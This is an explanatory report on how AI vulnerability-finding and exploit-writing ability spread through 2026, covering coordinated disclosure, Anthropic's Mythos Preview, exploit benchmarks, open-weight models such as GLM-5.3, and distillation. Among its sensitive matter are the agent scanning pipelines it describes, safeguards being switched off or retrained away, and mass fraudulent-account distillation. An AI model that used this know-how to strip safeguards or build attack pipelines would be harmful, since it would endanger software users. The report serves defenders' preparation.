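# The Spread of AI Hacking Capability Beyond a Single Developer, and How Defenders Can Prepare

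## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and what changed in April 2026

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let a person make a program do what its owner did not allow. Security specialists call these vulnerabilities, or flaws. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to gain something, such as control of a machine. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take skills that few people had. During 2025 and 2026, AI language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became good at both. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model so capable that the company would give it only to chosen organisations, and it expected other developers to have similar models before long. The announcement raised the questions of how quickly the ability will spread and what the people who look after software can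 do in the meantime.

### One flaw from beginning to end

Larkspur is an invented example of a free code library that reads scanned documents. Two volunteers maintain it. In 2014 one of them adds support for a new file format and forgets to check a number that each file supplies. An attacker can now use a specially made file to crash a program that uses Larkspur or, with more work, take it over. Nobody notices the mistake, and over the next twelve years a company builds Larkspur into its medical-records software, which a few hundred hospitals buy.

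CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, divides the usual process for handling a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An attacker can exploit the flaw at any of these stages.

In March 2026 a researcher discovers the missing check. If an attacker had discovered it first, the hospitals would have faced a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, and no update could have protected them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes the attacker developed using AI, the first such case the company has seen. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

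The researcher writes privately to the two volunteers. Secrecy protects the hospitals only until someone else finds the flaw or gets hold of the report. The volunteers have to reproduce the flaw, decide how urgent it is, write a patch (a change that removes the flaw) and check that harmless files still open. Because Larkspur is open source, the patched code appears in a public repository some time before the volunteers package it as a release. An attacker who watches the repository can see the patch before any hospital can install it.

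Then the volunteers publish the release and a short notice about the flaw. Specialists now call the flaw an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and has a patch, but many machines still lack that patch. Attackers can find the flaw much more easily than before, because comparing the old version with the new one shows which lines changed.

The hospitals remain exposed until the records company adds the corrected Larkspur to its product, tests it and ships it, and each hospital finds a night when it can restart the system. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, calls the records company's part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". The patch gap itself is the time between a patch's publication and its installation, and Willis insists that for the end user only installation counts as a fix. Attackers have done great damage in that interval. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck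 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

### Public records and private deadlines

When Larkspur's flaw becomes public, it gets an identifier from the CVE Program. *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. Partner organisations around the world assign the identifiers, which let the volunteers, the records company and the hospitals be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

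The catalogue of disclosed flaws has grown very fast. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news item, gives 48,150 records for 2025 and roughly 100,000 for 2026 by mid-November, though trackers differ by a few thousand. Most disclosed flaws never hurt anyone. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so, which means the number of exploited flaws has about doubled along with the total.

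Google Threat Intelligence Group and Anthropic define "zero-day" differently, so their totals measure different things. Google counts only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public, and its total was 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Anthropic's "thousands" of zero-days include any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, whether or not an attacker ever used it.

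The researcher who wrote privately to Larkspur's volunteers was following the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw only to the software's maker, allows an agreed time for repair, and then publishes. The private period protects users while the maker works, and the deadline keeps the maker from leaving the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Ninety days became the customary limit. Under the "90+30" policy that Project Zero adopted in 2021, a maker had 90 days to fix a flaw. If it met the deadline, Project Zero held back the details for another 30 days while users installed the patch. AI developers also adopted coordinated disclosure, including OpenAI in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

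In November 2026, two prominent finders of software flaws announced plans, within three days of each other, to shorten their 90-day disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old norms were based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that a second finder was unlikely to come along. The company now sees different finders discover the same flaw more often. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. It will still allow seven days for any flaw that attackers are already using. Project Zero will shorten its deadline more slowly, keeping 90 days for now and moving to 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Silvanovich wrote that her team finds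 several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

Project Zero chose the gradual schedule after software makers objected to a sudden change. Makers that could not meet a short deadline would leave users with flaws that were public but not yet fixed. They might also fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that did not, or stop trying to meet the deadline.

The two policies differ on how soon to publish technical details once a patch exists. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait because Silvanovich thinks attackers can now work out the details from the patch almost at once, so waiting creates "a false sense of secrecy". If she is right about attackers' speed, as the measurements so far suggest, Anthropic's delay mostly keeps information from defenders.

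### Why the defender's path is longer

Once Larkspur's patch is public, the volunteers, the records company and every hospital still have to finish their part of the work, and some will take much longer than others. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one hospital that has not finished. This imbalance long did less harm than it might have, because turning a patch into an exploit was slow, specialised work. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

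Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that time remains. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the April announcement, produced working exploits for eight of the 18. The first took just under an hour and the whole set about 12 hours. The patches had been in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before a release carried them to users, and Firefox is among the quickest products to update.

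On Windows, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a managed update service that the researchers treated as a relatively fast case, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices. It does not force a restart until day 11.

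These are laboratory results from a developer testing its own product. The Firefox exploits ran against the code engine alone, without the full browser's further defences. A real attacker must also find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the step that Xiao and colleagues timed is the one that used to delay attackers most, and real attacks show how little time defenders now have. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, and US federal cyber defenders issued an alert about it in February 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches, though they did not show that these groups had done so.

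### Closed models, open weights and agents

Who can obtain such a model depends on how its developer distributes it. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and sells access over the internet. It can monitor what users ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or retrain it, for example so that it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

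A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. When Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model on sale to the public, it built two of the Firefox exploits. Ordinary customers cannot switch off those safeguards, but people who download an open-weight model of equal skill can remove its safeguards themselves.

Researchers search for flaws by running a model as an agent, which means it repeatedly uses a tool, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the agent, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and guesses where a flaw might be. It runs the program to test the guess, revises it and tries again. It finally reports either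 a flaw, with evidence that others can reproduce, or that it found none.

Many copies of the model work at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another agent then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention. For many memory errors, an ordinary software tool can confirm the flaw, which filters out false alarms.

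Most runs find nothing notable, so the cost of a search comes from making many attempts. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious of them cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's best public model in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find many software flaws but could seldom exploit them. Carlini and colleagues had asked it to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided; Anthropic had not trained the new model specifically to write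 exploits.

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic employees with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

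However, the model failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build one for the FFmpeg flaw.

Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept their details private. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which allow it to prove later that it had them at the time but don't show how serious the flaws are. Experts hired by the company had reviewed 198 reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic's overall estimate applies that rate to thousands of unreviewed findings. This extrapolation is weak because the company sends the flaws that look most serious to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

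Anthropic held the model back mainly because it was worried about the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The company also lacked safeguards that it trusted to block the most dangerous outputs, and wanted to develop them on a weaker model first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*), so "withheld" is a slight overstatement. He expected other developers to match the model in six to 18 months.

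Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

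### The models that followed

Each date below is one by which the model was already in use; some had come out well before it.

- Early October 2026: GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, closed); Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed).
- Mid-November 2026: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models).
- End of November 2026: GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, closed).
- Start of December 2026: Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, also a Chinese developer of open-weight models).

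## What counts as a comparable capability

Graham's forecast that other developers would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months depends on what counts as a match. Within two days of the April announcement, the security firm AISLE reported that cheap models, some of them open-weight, had recovered much of the same analysis. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Both claims can be right because they concern different abilities.

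A model is comparable to a reference model if it can do a stated cyber task about as reliably, at a stated cost and with stated tools. Nobody can check a claim that two models are comparable without those details. A model that finds a flaw once in a hundred tries isn't comparable to one that finds it every second try, unless tries are so cheap that the extra ones add little to the total cost.

### Recognising, finding, exploiting, intruding

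Public debate about Mythos Preview often treats four abilities as one: recognising a flaw, finding it, exploiting it and carrying out a whole intrusion. In the case of Larkspur's missing check, a model that is shown the forty lines containing the mistake and asked what is wrong with them only has to recognise the flaw. To find it, the model must start from the whole medical-records system, with no clue where the flaw is or whether there is one. Exploiting it means turning a known flaw into working code that takes over the program. A whole intrusion means getting into a hospital's network, moving from machine to machine and reaching the patient records. An intruder with a stolen password may manage that without any new flaw.

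Finding flaws is harder than recognising them in code already known to be flawed, largely because most code has nothing wrong with it. Suppose a model reads 10,000 functions, correctly flags the only one with a flaw, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Somebody then has to read about 100 false reports to find the correct one. A test that uses only flawed code does not reveal this problem.

People also need different abilities for different purposes. Larkspur's volunteers want to find and fix flaws, which they can often do without writing an exploit. An attacker who waits for their patch can use it to locate the flaw, and then only has to write the exploit.

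### The model and the system around it

A model on its own reads and returns text. Its results also depend on the system people build around it: the tools it can use, how they divide up the search, the budget for repeated attempts, and any hints or corrections they supply.

The system a model runs in can have a very large effect on how many flaws it finds. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed flaws that let one user reach another user's data. The share of these flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three systems. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and included its own product in the comparison, so it had some interest in a big difference. A Mythos model found 20 of the 144 flaws, while 14 of the 16 other configurations, including the open-weight Kimi K3, found more.

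Semgrep's comparison does not establish that Kimi K3 is better than Mythos at finding flaws. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and it used a different method to match those results against the known flaws. Vendors now advertise "Mythos-class" products, and Semgrep notes that the phrase could refer to a model, a system or a particular product.

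### What AISLE's cheap models did

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Fort, reports AISLE's test of eight models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old mistake in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let a stranger take full control of any machine running its file-sharing service. Each model got only the function containing the mistake, a note that it handled network data and that a particular length value came from the sender, and a request for a security assessment. The models had no tools and one chance to answer. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

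The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The prompt told the models to consider what happens when certain numbers wrap around, which is the key to the flaw. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, called the code robust. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), points out that Mythos Preview did not have this hint.

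Fort did not at first check for false alarms on this code. A reader then gave the patched FreeBSD function to one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running each model three times on the flawed function and three times on the patched one. The six models that completed every run flagged the flawed code 18 times out of 18 and the patched code 12 times out of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored eight out of eight in the original FreeBSD test, so for most of the models that score is weak evidence that they can even recognize the flaw.

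Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their answers looked plausible, but he ran none of them, and no model proposed the step Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main obstacle. Fort disclosed these limits, but *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, a Schneier on Security post by Bruce Schneier, says that AISLE "reproduced Anthropic's published results" with smaller models. The experiment supports only the much narrower claim that GPT-OSS-120b could recognise both flaws when Fort showed it the right function, and could tell the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version.

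Fort's follow-up for AISLE, *System Over Model*, came closer to testing whether cheap models can find flaws. It describes a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model. One request asks the model for a briefing on the file, another asks it to look for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review discard weak findings. In the earlier test, GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the patched FreeBSD function every time. Inside the scanner, it raised no false alarms about that flaw, but it now missed the real flaw in the unpatched version in one run out of three.

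Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest model in OpenAI's range. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and some were real, including a bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old. The weekend's experiments cost under $100 in total model fees. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in a large codebase if people build the scanner and check its results. Fort expected this simple version to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's full system had found elsewhere, and he reported no success with it on the OpenBSD flaw.

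### Tests without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, running every test eight times. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, and no model described it completely. When given only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time.

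The same model did far better in another system. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 first divided the file into sections, then a separate agent examined each section and could consult the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. GPT-5.4 never found it, but both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Both had only partial success on two of Anthropic's other examples, in FFmpeg and in the encryption library wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc Security did not attempt any exploits or report the number of false alarms from the other sections.

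Semgrep and Vidoc Security graded answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but grading alone probably doesn't explain a change from none in eight to three in three. Anyone who had tested Opus 4.6 only with Semgrep's simple prompt would have wrongly concluded that the OpenBSD flaw was beyond it.

Both companies sell security tools, and both used flaws that were already famous. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, reports a programmer's own test of models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. The programmer included only flaws that Claude Opus could identify when pointed directly at them. When models were given only the name of the right file, the best of those that finished found four of the nine. These included GPT-5.5 and a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which had extra tries because the software running it kept crashing. One run per flaw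 is weak evidence, as the programmer admits, but the drop from nine to four, even with the right file named, gives some idea of how much harder it is to find a flaw than to recognise one.

### GLM-5.3 and what the benchmarks measure

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, some weeks before releasing its weights. In the announcement, Z.ai compared the model with the best American ones on three cyber benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules.

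CyberGym contains 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the patched one. Z.ai calls this vulnerability discovery, but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the model is triggering a known flaw. It adds that success depends heavily on the information supplied, with GPT-4.1's rate rising from 3.45% with the least context to 17.12% with the most.

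ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets the flawed version and the patch, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit with the normal defences switched on. ExploitBench divides the path from a first crash to control of the whole V8 process into 16 capabilities, and software checks each one. The score is the average share of those capabilities that the model reaches.

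ExploitGym tests models on about 900 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. For each flaw, the model gets a description and an input that triggers it. The model succeeds if it runs its own code on the target and retrieves a secret string, usually within two hours and with several defences switched off. Only exploits of the intended flaw count, although an attacker could use any flaw that works. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times under this rule and another 69 times through some other flaw, for a total of 226.

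Each of these benchmarks starts from a flaw that someone else has found, so none of them measures the ability to find flaws. They also don't measure the ability to carry out a whole intrusion, which testers assess using simulated networks called cyber ranges. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the following scores.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
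| CyberGym: flaws triggered | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: average share of capabilities reached | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited in 2 hours / 6 hours, out of 869 | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

Z.ai's table lists the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for Anthropic's model under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, attribute the same scores to Mythos 5.

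GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten flaws out of 1,507, in a single run. Chance alone could easily move a score in this range by a percentage point, so this is a tie. The scores are also near the top of the scale. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to work from, and suspects that the best models have roughly reached the highest score achievable on the test.

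The exploitation scores separate the models much more clearly. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which means that it reached a little under nine of the 16 capabilities on average, not that it exploited 54.4% of the flaws. A model can reach several of these capabilities without gaining full control. ExploitGym counts only complete exploits, and GLM-5.3 produced 105 in two hours, compared with 181 for Anthropic's model. After six hours, GLM-5.3 had produced 130, still fewer than Anthropic's model produced in two.

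GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos 5 at triggering flaws that someone has described to it, but well behind at exploiting them. It looks much stronger compared with the models of early 2026. In the trials Cheng and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws on ExploitGym and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Z.ai used slightly fewer tasks and adjusted the time limit for each model's speed, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but GLM-5.3 scored roughly two-thirds of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The statement by Fasano and colleagues is therefore reasonable if "similarly capable" means able to build complete exploits without help, but too strong if it means equally reliable.

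Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI safety institute measured GLM-5.3's exploit-writing ability at more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). However, GLM-5.3 did not improve on every task. In Semgrep's August test, it found 11.7% of the data-access flaws, while its predecessor found 16%.

### Whether Mythos Preview was exceptional

Schneier thinks that Mythos Preview was very good but not unique. He cites AISLE's work and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable when it was already on general sale. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Fort goes further and argues that the lasting advantage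 lies in the system and the expertise built into it. AISLE, which Schneier advises according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sells such a system, while Anthropic sells Mythos Preview.

Anthropic bases its case on scale, autonomy and exploitation. Mythos Preview searched entire programs unaided and then built the exploits itself. The evidence on exploitation is strong. For 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, it built an exploit that gained full control of V8. No other model did so in the standard set-up. The only other success on the scoreboard covered two flaws and needed a proprietary system.

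Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found a reason people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one.

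Anthropic's most quoted exploitation figure is Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits, which came from 250 attempts on 50 known flaws. Every attempt began with a crash that someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed the browser's outer defences, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains. Opus 4.6 was tested under the same conditions, so Mythos Preview's advance over it is real, but the 72% success rate does not apply to a complete browser.

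It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Epoch AI warns that Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Those tools had already scanned curl heavily, so there may have been little left to find, although Fort says that AISLE later found six flaws there that Mythos had missed. However, the security company XBOW, which had early access, judged Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at finding candidate flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

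Carlini and colleagues tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together, on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest step, full control of the program, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. Fort assumed that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If that is about right, several runs of Opus 4.6 might have matched Mythos Preview's crash count for the same money. They would be very unlikely to have produced ten takeovers, since Opus 4.6 got past the second step only once in 7,000 runs.

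## Why developers expect the capability to spread

Mythos Preview had a clear lead in building exploits, but Anthropic did not expect it to last. Two months before the April announcement, its main rival, OpenAI, predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, gives the reasons: techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow and open alternatives improve. By late August, both companies and more than 100 others were warning that organisations had only months to prepare, according to an Axios report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

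Some of these companies sell the models, and a developer who thinks the capability will spread anyway has an easier time justifying its own decision to build it. The argument therefore needs checking on its merits. It has four premises:

1. Hacking skill comes with general skill at writing code and carrying out long tasks, so any developer who improves the one gains the other.
2. Several developers are improving those general skills.
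3. The cost of a given level of performance falls quickly.
4. Some developers publish their models' weights.

If hacking skill comes with general skill, and several developers are building generally skilled models, several developers will end up with dangerous models, though they could all still guard them. For the capability to reach attackers with modest budgets, it also has to become cheap, and someone has to give such a model away or lose control of it.

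### Hacking skill as a by-product

The main evidence for the first premise is Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues add that the improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. This is plausible, since it would be hard to teach a model to repair memory errors without teaching it what those errors let an attacker do.

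Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically so that it would get better at finding flaws. Its cyber skill was therefore not a by-product, although Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page reports that the skill "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from post-training.

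Anthropic's own case is also open to some doubt. Four days after the announcement, Millidge (2026) argued from published results in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos* that the jump probably came from targeted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose results a computer can check. He and Anthropic could both be partly right, because heavy practice on checkable programming tasks might improve hacking even if none of the tasks involved an attack.

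Z.ai's scores, a rough test of the premise, suggest that hacking skill does not simply follow general skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did about equally well on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark (67.5 and 66.9), and Kimi K3 was slightly ahead on Toolathlon, which tests tool use (76.5 to 73.0). But on ExploitGym, which tests exploit building, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 flaws in two hours and Kimi K3 exploited 36. With six hours, the gap was smaller but still large, at 130 to 70.

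General skill did help. Kimi K3's 36 is more than double the 15 that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in Cheng and colleagues' trials, though the conditions differed somewhat. But the premise is too strong as stated, because general skill gives a model only part of the capability. A developer can add much of the rest by having the model practice on cyber tasks, which is fairly easy to automate because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

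The weaker premise still supports the expectation of spread, because many developers will want the skill for defensive products. But it also means developers have more choice than Anthropic's account suggests. A developer who left out the cyber practice would probably have a noticeably less dangerous model.

### Several developers on the same path

By August 2026, several developers had models that were similarly good at triggering flaws someone had already described. In Z.ai's comparison, models from four Chinese developers (Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba) scored between 78.5% and 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests this skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

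Fewer developers were close to the leader in exploitation, and fewer still in carrying out whole intrusions. Epoch AI collected results on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks built by the testing company Irregular. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Large budgets were evidently not enough to bring every developer to the same level.

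OpenAI was the clearest second case. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The second premise therefore holds for a handful of developers, which is enough for the argument.

### Falling cost

In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimated how fast a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, he calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates since 2023. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

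*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives one example of falling prices. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold.

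None of the five benchmarks measures hacking, and the rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites separate estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another.

Mythos Preview built Windows exploits for about $2,000 each. If cyber costs fell at the slower of those two rates, a year later the same exploit would cost about $620. At Roodman's rate it would cost about $150, and at the faster rate about $80. Nobody has shown that any of these rates applies to exploits.

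For an organised criminal group, though, the main obstacle was getting access to the model, not paying $2,000. Falling cost matters more for searches that need thousands of attempts, such as the OpenBSD search that cost Anthropic nearly $20,000, and for attackers with many small targets that would not repay an expensive attack.

Tabarrok draws a different conclusion from the same figures. Leading closed models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so he thinks open models threaten them less than people suppose. His point is about commercial competition, but it also matters for security, because low prices help attackers most when they can use a model that nobody supervises.

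### Published weights

Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times.

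Few people can run the full model at home. It has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so a user has to buy or rent a powerful server. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On general tests in 2025, the best open models that fitted on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

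Z.ai had a serious argument for publishing, which is that attackers will get such tools anyway and defenders need ones that nobody can withhold from them. Its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, by the company's own count, and it offered to scan open-source projects. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI developers as heavily open-weight, so Z.ai is unlikely to be the last to publish a model of this kind. One published model with this capability is enough for it to spread, even if most developers don't publish theirs.

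### Learning from a rival's model

The four premises are about developers who do the work themselves. People can also take capability from somebody else's model, for example through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can use the same technique to avoid much of the time and money spent on the original.

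Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

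The targets included coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic did not report any attempt to copy hacking skill specifically, but if general skill contributes to hacking ability, the copying would improve that as well. How much the copying helped is unclear. Anthropic claims that the three developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but gives no measurement. It competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips, so it has reasons to see the effect as large. Z.ai, which later built the strongest open-weight model on the exploitation tests, was not among the three.

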